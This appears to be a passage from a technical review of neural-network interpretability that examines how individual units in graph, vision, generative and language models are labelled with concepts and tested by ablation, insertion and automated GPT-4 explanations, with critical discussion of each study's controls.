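A graph network processes items joined by links, such as the atoms in a molecule. Each layer updates the numbers for every item (or *node*) using those of its neighbours. A unit therefore has one activity value per node, and a concept can be a rule that is true or false for each node.

Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, use the nodes that satisfy a rule in place of outlined pixels. For molecules, the basic rules include "is a carbon atom", "is next to an oxygen atom" and "has exactly three neighbours". A beam search then combines them into formulas, as in the work of Mu and Andreas. The score for a rule is

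IoU × (the unit's activity on nodes that satisfy the rule / its total activity)

averaged over all graphs, using whichever activity threshold gives the highest result.

In networks trained to predict whether molecules cause mutations, some units matched carbon rings and others matched nitro groups (NO₂). Chemists had already linked both structures to mutations, which makes these labels more credible. In networks trained to separate action films from romances by the links between their actors, many units had a perfect score of 1.

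Xuanyuan and colleagues conclude that their concepts are more interpretable than those found in vision and language networks, and suggest this is because their graph networks have at most three layers. But the scores are too different to support the comparison. Suppose 70% of the atoms in a molecule are carbon, and a unit is equally active on every atom. For "is a carbon atom", the IoU and the share of activity are both 0.7, so the score is 0.49, although the unit doesn't distinguish carbon from other atoms. For the same unit, "is not an iodine atom", which is true of almost every atom, would score close to 1. On the real molecules, most units scored around 0.5.

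The perfect scores on films are also easy to explain. The film data describe actors only by their links, so the units can respond to little except the number of links around each actor, and every rule in the list is based on such numbers.

A unit's role can be unclear even when its label is precise. In the film network, one unit matched actors with at most seven links and was strong evidence for an action film, while another matched actors with at most five links and was strong evidence for a romance.

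Scores also tended to fall as training continued. Two molecule networks trained for 100 and 400 passes through the data were equally accurate, but one had much more interpretable units. Xuanyuan and colleagues see a possible trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Another explanation is that the architecture alone produces many of the matches. Even with random weights, a unit in a shallow graph network is a fairly simple function of a node's type and neighbours, which is also what the rules describe. Xuanyuan and colleagues included networks trained for a single pass, but no untrained ones, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

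More recent work on graphs puts less emphasis on scoring existing units. *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (2025) criticises GCNeuron, which appears to be this method, because people have to write its rules separately for each dataset and its score doesn't show how several concepts combine to produce a prediction. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer*, add a layer that learns to predict chosen concepts, so the network's answer depends on them by design. This avoids having to match units with concepts afterwards, but it doesn't explain the units of an ordinary graph network.

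### Text models that read images

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, start with a unit's role, whereas the methods above start with its label and consider its role later, if at all. They studied a captioning system built from separately trained parts. An image network trained without text divides a picture into 196 patches, and a single linear layer converts each patch into an input for GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. GPT-J's weights stay fixed, so its units did not learn from pictures.

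They found and labelled units in four steps:

1. Generate a caption and take its first noun, such as "horse".
2. For each MLP neuron, multiply its value at a patch by the rate at which the noun's score changes with that value. This roughly estimates how much the neuron contributes to the noun.
3. Take the 100 neurons with the highest estimates, and use each one's output weights to find the ten words or word pieces it makes most likely.
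4. Keep the neurons for which at least seven of the ten are English words of three letters or more. About half pass.

The label therefore lists words that the unit promotes, rather than describing what activates it. Schwettmann and colleagues tested the lists against the pictures using CLIPScore, which measures how well a text fits an image. The lists scored 23.4, compared with 21.7 when they paired pictures with the wrong units and 23.6 for the system's own captions.

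The same measure suggests that the linear layer does not simply translate pictures into words, because the words nearest to its outputs fitted the pictures no better than the words nearest to random inputs. The translation seems to happen in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-J's 28, where most of the chosen units were.

They also computed each unit's IoU with object outlines drawn by people, using the same kind of patch grid as for a vision transformer. In all 12 categories tested, the chosen units outlined the object better than random units from the same layers. This comparison is more informative than a fixed IoU cut-off, because both groups are scored with the same objects, grid and threshold. But the selection favours units with strong activity at patches that matter to the caption, so a stricter control would use random units that are equally active.

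In a further test, units chosen from training pictures of ten ImageNet classes tended to be more active on new pictures of their own class than on new pictures of the other classes.

When Schwettmann and colleagues removed the 6,400 units with the highest estimates (about 1.4% of GPT-J's MLP neurons), the noun's probability fell by 80% on average. Removing 6,400 random units from the same layers barely changed it. In one example, removing 50 chosen units changed "a man surfing on a wave" to "a man in a kayak on a lake".

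This is good evidence that the chosen units affect the captions, but weaker evidence for their labels. The units were chosen because they seemed to support the noun, so the fall in its probability mainly confirms those estimates. A direct test of the labels would remove every unit whose word list mentions horses, then check whether "horse" becomes less likely than other nouns, as Wu and colleagues did with sounds. Schwettmann and colleagues also studied only one system, so similar units may not exist in models that learn from pictures and text together.

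### Which controls the studies used

Only the two studies that removed units compared them with random ones.

| Study | Random units | Random or shuffled labels | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khakzar and colleagues, X-rays | no | no | no, only pretrained starting points |
| Salahuddin and colleagues, mammograms | no | no | no |
| Wu and colleagues, sound | yes, for removal | no | no |
| Xuanyuan and colleagues, graphs | no | no | no, but some networks trained for one pass |
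| Schwettmann and colleagues, captions | yes, for IoU and removal | yes, units paired with the wrong pictures | no |

An untrained network would be the easiest control to add because it needs no new labels. The effect could be large, judging by the AlexNet that had barely begun training. Hearts and lungs are in roughly the same place in every chest X-ray, so an untrained DenseNet would show how many of the 100 detectors could arise from that layout alone.

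## Removing and forcing units in classifiers and image generators

Researchers test whether a unit plays the role its label suggests by changing its activity and observing the effect on the output. *Ablation* removes the unit by fixing its activity, usually at zero, regardless of the input. *Insertion* forces the activity to a high value. The first large ablation study seemed to show that removing the units that responded most selectively had little effect.

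### Selective units and overall performance

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed units from three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They measured each unit's *class selectivity*, which is its CCMAS for the class that activates it most. This is the difference between the unit's average activity on that class (μ_max) and on all the others (μ_rest), divided by the sum of the two averages.

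Removing more selective units did not consistently raise a network's error more than removing less selective ones. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in error after its removal was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Removing selective units from the ResNet-50 did no more harm than removing others.

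The negative correlation is partly an effect of depth. Selectivity rose from early to late layers, while removing units did more damage in early layers, so pooling the layers would produce a negative correlation even if there were none within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues analysed the layers separately, they found no relationship between selectivity and damage in the later ones.

They concluded that highly selective units may even be harmful, and that methods for understanding networks through such units may mislead. But they noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as beds or wheels.

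Averaging accuracy over all classes also makes selective units look less important. A unit with a selectivity of 1 is inactive for every class but one, so fixing it at zero can't change the network's answers for the others. With 365 equally common classes, this can lower overall accuracy by at most 1/365, or 0.27 percentage points. The limit doesn't apply to less selective units. This matters less for CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the images.

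### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how removing individual units changed accuracy on each class. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, they removed a conv5 unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Those two classes account for about 0.1 points of the overall fall. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points.

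More than half of the conv5 units, when removed, lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class. Since this counts only the worst of 365 classes, some loss is bound to appear by chance. If removing a unit changed the answer on 10 of the 200 test pictures in each class, with gains and losses equally likely, the worst class would typically lose about 4 points. Chance could therefore explain some of the smaller losses, but probably not most of those above 10 points.

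A better control is to rotate the layer at random, as in the 2017 experiment, and remove one of the new axes instead of a unit. Zhou and colleagues found that this damaged the worst-affected class less than removing a unit did, in both AlexNet and a ResNet-18. Removing a unit therefore concentrates damage in particular classes much more than removing a random direction does.

Both groups were right about what they measured. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing more selective units does less damage to overall accuracy, but found that it does more damage to the worst-affected class. A unit's best IoU with a Broden concept also predicted damage to that class, but less strongly than selectivity did, presumably because a unit that detects beds is useful for recognizing several kinds of room.

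They also tested whether a unit's concept scores reveal which class depends on it most. They trained five copies of the AlexNet from different random weights. They then trained a simple classifier on three copies to predict the worst-affected class from a unit's IoU with every concept, and tested it on the other two. It was right for 38.67% of the units. Guessing at random among the 365 classes would be right for 0.27%, although some classes may be worst affected more often than others.

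This is some of the best evidence that concept scores carry information about a unit's role, and that they still do in retrained copies of the same network. Concept scores effectively tied with class selectivity (38.08%) and a measure of correlation with the classes (38.28%). Zhou and colleagues report that concept scores beat both, but two copies have only 512 conv5 units between them, and the three methods were right about 198, 195 and 196 units respectively.

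### Twenty units for a ski resort

Recognizing youth hostels presumably depends on other units besides the bed unit. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) asked how many units a class needs. They used a VGG-16 with 512 units in its last convolutional layer, trained on the same 365 scene classes. For each class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one hurt accuracy on training pictures. They then removed groups of units and measured the drop in accuracy on new pictures, so that luck in the ranking would not inflate the result.

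The accuracy for one class is *balanced*, meaning the average of the share of ski resorts that the network recognises and the share of other scenes that it correctly rejects, so guessing gives 50%.

| Units removed | Balanced accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
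| the 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

If the network rarely mistakes another scene for a ski resort, then by these figures it recognises about 63% of ski resorts when intact, 28% without the four units and 7% without the twenty. Removing the 20 most important units for a class left an average balanced accuracy of 53.0% over all 365 classes.

It is less certain from the last row that twenty units are also nearly enough on their own, because a balanced accuracy of 77.7% is compatible with many false positives. A network that recognised 95% of ski resorts but also labelled 40% of all other scenes as ski resorts would score about the same. The reduced network's overall accuracy of 2.1% suggests that it does give some answers far too often.

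The four units most important to the ski resort class matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, all plausible parts of the scene. Bau and colleagues chose these units for their effect before looking at the labels, so the match does test the labels, though four units are only an illustration. More informative evidence comes from the whole layer, where units that ranked among the top four for many classes had higher IoU scores than those that did so for one class or none. In this network, then, a low IoU often indicates a narrow role, perhaps because Broden-like labels describe common objects better than the details of a single scene.

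The study also examined *adversarial attacks*, changes to a picture that are too small to see but alter the network's answer. When an attack made the network label a ski resort as a bedroom, activity fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees and rose in units for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 attacked pictures, the units that changed most were those that ablation had identified as important to the old and new classes. The attack was not designed around those units, so this is a useful independent check.

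### Matching units to objects in generated pictures

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) trains a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into a picture, against a second network that learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. In a classifier, the picture causes a unit's activity, but the generator's units are active before the picture exists. A tree unit in the generator therefore can't be detecting a tree, though it may help to produce one.

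In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied generators trained on pictures of places such as churches, kitchens and bedrooms. They used a segmentation model to outline the objects in generated pictures, then computed the IoU between each unit's activity and the outlines, much as in Network Dissection. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables of different colours, materials and shapes with an IoU of 0.34. This is higher than the scores for classifiers, but they chose the threshold separately for each pair of unit and concept, which makes high scores easier to reach.

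Raters mostly agreed with the method's labels for units in one layer of a living-room generator. For 201 of the layer's 512 units, at least half of the raters gave the same description. The method had a confident label for 154 of those units, and most raters accepted 149 of the labels. For one of the other five, raters had seen mostly sofas in the unit's top 20 pictures, while the method counted mostly ceilings in a sample of 1,000.

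### Switching trees off and doors on

Bau and colleagues then changed the units' activity and generated the same pictures again. Ablation set a group of units to zero. Insertion set them to k, their average activity at places where the object normally appears. The *average causal effect* (ACE) of a group of units on trees is

ACE = (share of tree pixels after insertion) − (share after ablation)

divided by the usual share of tree pixels, so that rare and common objects are comparable. If trees normally cover 20% of the pixels, 35% after insertion and 8% after ablation, the ACE is 0.27 / 0.20, or 1.35.

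Because there are far too many groups of 20 units to test them all, the method gives each unit a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly to intervene on it. It starts from the units' IoU scores and adjusts the weights to raise the ACE, with a penalty on large weights. The 20 units with the highest weights form the group.

In the church generator, removing tree units made trees shrink or vanish and left the buildings intact. The generator filled the gaps with the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. Removing units chosen for their causal effect eliminated more trees than removing the same number chosen by IoU. Still, in the 2020 study, removing the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees cut tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 images. A high IoU score was therefore a good guide to a unit's role here, though measuring causal effect was a better one.

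The clearest comparison with random units involves units linked to visual flaws. The researchers looked through the pictures that most activated each unit and picked 20 units that were active where the generator had produced distorted patches. Removing these units lowered a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures from 43.16 to 27.14, while removing 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human raters preferred the repaired pictures 72.4% of the time.

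Some objects were hard to remove. Switching off 20 units erased most people, curtains and windows from conference rooms, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned that some objects are not optional, such as chairs in a conference room or a window in a bedroom. A simpler explanation, which could apply in some cases, is that enough units for the object remain on to keep producing it. The living-room generator, for example, had 65 units that matched sofas, so switching off any 20 of them would leave 45. Switching off larger groups of chair units would help to distinguish the two explanations.

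### Why forcing a unit on is a stronger test

Suppose most churches with trees also have lawns. A unit that produces grass will then be active in many pictures with trees, and if its activity spreads a little beyond the lawn, it may get a fairly high IoU for "tree". Testing more pictures from the same generator would not reveal the mistake, because lawns and trees would still occur together.

When a researcher forces the unit on, its activity no longer depends on whatever usually makes grass and trees appear together. Any change in the picture must therefore come from how later layers use that activity. If the unit produces grass, more grass will appear, and the number of trees should stay about the same.

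Insertion can also reveal effects that ablation misses. If two units can each produce a door, removing one may change nothing, but forcing either of them on where there was no door should still add one. A positive result shows that the unit can produce the object its label names, but not that the network normally relies on that unit to do so.

A positive result is less surprising when more units are forced on. If every unit at a location is set to its average value for doors, the later layers receive roughly what they would receive at a door, so they should produce a door whatever the individual units do. In the door experiment, Bau and colleagues forced on 20 of 512 units, about 4% of the layer, and left the rest alone, so the result is much stronger evidence about the role of those 20. It still tests them as a group, so one or two of them could contribute nothing.

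Another weakness is that the experiment used the same segmentation model to choose the units and to measure the result. If that model tends to mislabel some kind of dark rectangle as a door, the error will affect both steps. Bau and colleagues found a related problem in an older bedroom generator, where the model detected sky and ground in distorted pictures.

### Doors that do not appear

The effect of forcing on the same 20 door units depended heavily on the location in the picture. On a building, a door usually appeared, with a size, style and angle that suited the wall. This worked best where there was already a window. In the sky or on a tree, producing a door was almost impossible. The 2020 study found the same pattern when it repeated the intervention at every location in 10,000 pictures.

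Bau and colleagues followed the change through the later layers to see where the doors were lost. When they made the same change at different locations in the fourth layer, its effect grew until it peaked in the twelfth layer, and the effect on the last feature layer was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. So the later layers' response to the door signal depends on the activity around it. The researchers could not explain how these layers suppress the signal in the sky.

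The label "door" is therefore slightly too strong. These units seem to do something closer to adding a door where the surroundings allow it. An IoU can't capture this condition, because the units are seldom active in the sky in ordinary pictures.

### Training for more or less selectivity

Both ablation and insertion start from a finished network. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, objected that ablation shows only what happens when a unit disappears from a network that learned to work with it. It can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. They therefore changed the training itself, by minimising

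classification error − α × (average class selectivity)

A negative α makes the units less selective, and a positive α makes them more selective. The researchers trained 20 copies of a network for each value of α.

The table shows results for a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.12 | about the same as with α = 0 |
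| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| 5 | higher | about 25% |

Reducing selectivity by more than a third raised accuracy by 2 points. Increasing it lowered accuracy even at the smallest value tested. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

A network could satisfy the penalty by rotating its selectivity away from single units and onto other directions. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this rotation by searching each layer for the direction with the highest class selectivity. That direction became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it stayed about as selective as before. Rotation therefore can't explain the whole effect, but some may have occurred in those two layers, where object detectors are most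 common.

These results are compatible with the bed unit finding, because one network can depend on a bed unit to recognise youth hostels while another, trained differently, recognises them without one. The stage of training may matter too. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity is important for learning in the first passes through the training data, even if a finished network can do without much of it. Selectivity can also affect more than accuracy on clean pictures. The paper describes a follow-up in which more selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks and less made them more robust to natural disturbances of the input.

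### Class selectivity is not concept alignment

These experiments concern class selectivity, which compares a unit's average activity between the classes the network can output. Concept alignment instead compares a unit's activity with something in the picture, which may occur in many classes or only in part of one, so the experiments are not evidence that networks do better without concept units.

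CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. In a network trained on it, a hypothetical unit that perfectly detects the wheels of cars and lorries, responding equally to both classes and not at all to the rest, would have μ_max = 1 and μ_rest = 1/9, so its selectivity would be 0.80. A perfect detector of animals would have μ_rest = 5/9 and a selectivity of only 0.29. A unit that responds to open water might be active almost only on ship images and score close to 1, although "ship" is the wrong label for it.

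The penalty would therefore act strongly on the wheel and water units and much less on the animal unit. A network with low class selectivity could still contain many units for broad, nameable concepts. Nobody in this dispute seems to have measured that, although it would be simple to run Network Dissection on the 20 copies at each value of α and check whether the number of detectors falls with selectivity.

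### What removal can miss

Redundancy is the best-known problem. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that several units can represent the same feature, which made the network robust to damage. One network could recover to within 4 percentage points of its original performance even after losing about 80% of the filters in its most important layers. Removing redundant units one at a time will therefore underestimate the importance of each one. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that when researchers removed several units together, selectivity looked mildly beneficial after all.

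A network can also compensate during training. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with 50% dropout on its conv5 units. Single conv5 units then mattered much less to any one class, and far fewer units in the layer matched a concept. But single units in conv4, the layer before, mattered more. Some of the network's reliance on specialised units had moved to conv4, which a test of conv5 alone would miss.

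The damage from removing a unit also depends on the value that replaces its activity. A value that the unit rarely takes may push later layers into states that never occurred in training, in which case the damage reflects this unusual input as much as the loss of the unit. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average did significantly more damage than fixing them at zero, although the average might seem the natural choice.

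Fixing a unit at zero makes sense if the unit is selective. Suppose a bed unit has an activity of 10 on 5% of pictures and 0 on the rest, so its average is 0.5. Fixing it at zero leaves 95% of the pictures unchanged. Fixing it at 0.5 adds a weak bed signal to all of those pictures, at a value the unit never takes naturally. For a unit that is always active at around 10, zero would be the unnatural choice. A comparison between units can therefore depend on how well the replacement value suits each unit.

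### What activates a unit and what the unit contributes

Researchers can separate a unit's activity from its effect even without an intervention. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, estimate each hidden unit's *contribution* to the network's answer on each picture. The simplest version multiplies the unit's activity by its effect on the score, as Schwettmann and colleagues did for caption words. If a unit has an activity of 5, and raising it by 1 would lower the score for "panda" by 0.4, its contribution to "panda" is −2, so the unit counts against that answer even though it is strongly active.

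For most of their results, they use *integrated gradients*, a more careful version that averages these rates over ten steps from a baseline input to the real picture. This makes the contributions of a layer add up to the total change in the score. They computed these contributions for 50,000 ImageNet pictures in a ResNet-50.

In every layer examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer units than activity was. Many units respond to something in a picture that has little bearing on the answer, such as an edge in the background, and a concept score counts those responses in full. In early layers, units with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones, but this pattern did not hold in later layers.

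Melander and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions to find *modes*, groups of units that tend to contribute together, and a second one on the activity for comparison. For each ImageNet class, they took the mode that tracked the class best and removed the units with the most weight in it. When they used contribution modes instead of activity modes, they had to remove fewer units to destroy the network's accuracy on the target class, and they did less harm to other classes. For black widow spiders, removing 2% of the units in a layer was enough to eliminate most of the network's accuracy on the class.

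Contributions have some built-in advantage because they are calculated for the network's top answer, which is usually the correct class. It isn't surprising that they identify the units on which that class depends. The comparison does show that the most active units are often not those units. It provides no direct evidence about human concepts, because Melander and colleagues matched modes with ImageNet classes rather than with objects or textures.

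The two diverged more sharply in the vision transformer ViT-B. In the deeper half of its residual stream, removing the coordinates most prominent in a class's activity mode hurt other classes more than the class itself. Melander and colleagues suggest that these coordinates carry information about the class while working against it, as inhibitory cells do in the retina. The result rests on small samples, ten pictures per class in each trial, and the coordinates have no privileged basis.

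The MLP neurons, which do have one, gave a milder version of the same result. In the last layers, their modes still tracked the classes closely, but removing the neurons with the most weight in a mode reduced performance on its class no more than on the others. A large effect was unlikely, since removing a block's whole MLP lowers the network's performance by only about 10%. Freiesleben argues that units often lack the functional role of the concepts they supposedly represent, and these late neurons are a better example of that than the bed unit in AlexNet.

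## Written explanations of language-model neurons and their scores

Language models contain the same kind of MLP neuron as ViT-B, with one activity value for each token, which here is a word or part of a word. But text has nothing like Broden's outlined objects. A researcher who suspects that a neuron responds to weekdays can search for "Thursday", but finding every token that belongs to a sarcastic remark or a comparison is much harder. The list of possible concepts is also open-ended, since a neuron might respond to one word, a spelling pattern, a grammatical role or a whole subject. When Mu and Andreas used a fixed list of words and parts of speech, one of their highest-scoring formulas fitted almost any pair of sentences.

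Since 2023, researchers have often had another language model write a neuron's label in plain English. This removes the limit on vocabulary but makes the label harder to test, because someone first has to decide which tokens it covers.

### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, did this for all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions and also tested them:

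1. **Record.** Run many short pieces of text through GPT-2 XL and record the neuron's activity on every token.
2. **Explain.** Show GPT-4 the excerpts with the highest activity, along with the activity of each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. **Simulate.** Give GPT-4 only this description and some excerpts, and have it predict the neuron's activity on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
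4. **Score.** Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activity. This is the *simulation score*.

In the third step, the predicted activity is the average of the possible values, weighted by the probability GPT-4 gives each one. If GPT-4 gives a 70% probability to 10 and 30% to 0, the predicted activity is 7.

Suppose a neuron is described as responding to "days of the week" but responds only to "Wednesday". On the six words "not on Thursday but on Wednesday", its real activity might be 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 9 and the predicted activity 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 10. The correlation is 0.63, even though one of the two predicted responses is wrong. On text that mentions Wednesday but no other day, the same description would score 1.

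*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) reports that the first step uses 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens, of which GPT-4 receives the top five. *Automated Interpretability*, the course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives 50,000 excerpts and the top 20. In both accounts, GPT-4 sees only the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly, which make up less than 0.05% of the total.

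Bills and colleagues also proposed an *ablation score*, which measures whether the predicted activity has the same effect on GPT-2 XL's output as the real activity:

ablation score = 1 − D(predicted) / D(average)

Here D(predicted) is how far the output probabilities move, on average, when the neuron's real values are replaced with the predicted ones. D(average) is how far they move when the neuron is fixed at its average value. The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical probabilities. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction that does no better than the average value scores 0.

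The ablation score takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. A high ablation score doesn't show that a neuron matters, because when a neuron has almost no effect on the output, both distances are tiny but their ratio can still give a score near 1.

### Scores in GPT-2 XL

Most of the explanations scored badly. The average was 0.151, and in most layers the most common scores were close to 0. OpenAI's shorter account, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8. A later count found about 1,700, roughly 0.6% of all the neurons. A correlation of 0.8 means that the prediction accounts for 64% of the variation in activity on the scored text. According to OpenAI, most of these well-explained neurons are not very interesting.

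A score can be low because the neuron is polysemantic, because GPT-4 described a clear pattern poorly, or because it wrote a good description and then failed to apply it. Bills and colleagues found signs that poor descriptions were partly responsible, since stronger explainers raised the average score and people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4. Scores also improved when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its description.

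Scores fell from early to late layers, and they fell sharply as the model being explained grew. OpenAI suggests that larger models may score lower because later layers may be harder to explain. The method may also be poorly suited to later layers, because the description covers only the text up to the current token, while a neuron near the output may have more to do with the next word.

Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that are easier to explain than single neurons. They started from a random direction and alternated between writing an explanation for it and adjusting the direction to fit that explanation better. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Some of this advantage comes from the search itself, which adjusts directions to raise the same kind of score used in the comparison. Sparse autoencoders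 can also find such directions, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) also found the autoencoders' features much more interpretable than neurons.

### Errors among the most confident explanations

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a score of 0.8 is high enough to rely on. The researchers took a random sample of 300 from the roughly 1,700 neurons that had scored at least 0.8. They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on every string that fits the explanation, and on no others.

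Huang and colleagues tested the first half of the claim by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. The neuron was active on 64% of them on average (precision). They tested the second half by searching a large body of text for strings that activate the neuron and having GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fits the explanation. About 50% did (recall). The average F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for explanations paired with random neurons. When they checked GPT-3.5's work by hand, over 95% of the sentences were valid.

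One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active for "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, labelled "color-related words", was not active for "magenta".

An explanation can contain these errors and still get a high simulation score because each score came from only ten excerpts, five where the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Oikarinen and colleagues showed in their audit that such samples often fail to reveal that a label is too broad.

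The test by Huang and colleagues is strict in two ways. It counts any activity above zero as a response, although GPT-4 based its explanation only on the strongest activity. It also gives every word on the list equal weight. A colour neuron that responds to "red" and "blue" but misses the rarer "magenta" has a lower error rate in ordinary text than on a list of 20 colours. The error rate for strong responses to common words is probably lower, but it would have to be much lower before researchers could safely use the label "days of the week" in place of the neuron.

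The study also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between F1 and the simulation score. Every neuron in the sample had a simulation score of at least 0.8, which weakens this evidence against the score, because even a useful score might not correlate with F1 over such a narrow range.

Several neurons in a layer often have similar explanations, so Huang and colleagues also tried combining these neurons. They trained a simple classifier on the activity of N neurons with similar explanations and compared it with one trained on N random neurons from the same layer.

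| Neurons combined | F1, similar explanations | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

With 16 neurons, the explanations add almost nothing. The layer contains the information, but a classifier can extract it nearly as well from neurons chosen without using the explanations.

### Copying activity from one sentence to another

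Huang and colleagues then tested whether GPT-2 XL uses the neurons as their explanations suggest. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If a neuron carries the year, copying its activity from a run on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They call this an *interchange intervention*. It avoids one problem with fixing a neuron at zero, because the copied value is one the neuron takes naturally.

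They chose common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together cover about 80,000 of the explanations. For each concept, they used tasks that depend on it, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming the capital of a country. They then changed the top 1% of a layer's neurons, then the top 6%, and so on up to 100%, ranking the neurons in three ways:

- at random
- by how well their explanations matched the concept, using the scores from GPT-4
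- by how much more active they were on the concept's tokens than on other tokens in the test sentences

Neurons chosen by their explanations did about as well as random ones on most tasks. They did better only on numbers, and even there they did far worse than neurons chosen by activity alone. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in the activity ranking accounted for 80% of the effect. The study found no single neuron whose activity could change the answer on any task.

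The last result is only weak evidence against the explanations. A layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, and one that supplies a hundredth of the evidence for "2001" could be labeled correctly and still be unable to change the answer by itself. The tie with random neurons is much stronger evidence against the explanations, because that comparison changes large groups of neurons. The third ranking had some advantage because it used the test sentences themselves, but it shows that neurons with a strong effect existed.

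### One BERT neuron in three collections of text

Neither the simulation scores nor the study by Huang and colleagues shows what happens when the text changes. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) had already examined this for BERT, a language model from 2018, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the same unmodified model and looked at the ten sentences from each collection that activated a unit most. The table shows the patterns in their examples for unit 221 of the last layer.

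| Collection | Sentences | What the strongest examples have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | 164,246 | They ask about the meaning of a song. |
| Wikipedia passages used for question answering | 58,645 | They begin with a date and describe an event. |
| Novels | 198,085 | Someone takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. |

Anyone who saw only the Quora questions would probably have been confident that this was a song unit. The case was not rare, as annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across the collections.

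Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that two facts together produce the effect. The collections occupy different regions of BERT's activity space, so the sentences that activate a unit most strongly come from different regions in each collection. Within each region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the top ten tend to resemble one another even if the unit doesn't track what they share. Annotators may also see patterns that aren't there, as they did in 14% of the sets of random sentences.

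The study compares single units with random directions, a control missing from most of the work on vision transformers. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single units and in 82% of the sets for random directions. In Network Dissection's rotation experiment, by contrast, random directions had far fewer detectors than the original units. The type of unit may explain the difference. This study used the 768 coordinates of BERT's final output, read at a marker token that stands for the whole sentence, rather than MLP neurons. These coordinates have no privileged basis.

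The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how often MLP neurons change their apparent meaning. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which promote one particular next word may not change in this way, because they promote that word whatever the context. Its evidence is that the strongest examples for each neuron came from at least two parts of a varied text collection, which is a fairly easy criterion to meet.

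Some BERT units track the same word in all four collections of sentences, but most of the patterns visible in one collection don't carry over to the others. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by a unit's activity and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. In a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of the pairs of units and words, compared with 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of the pairs, though chance would almost never produce that.

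### Sparse probes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters

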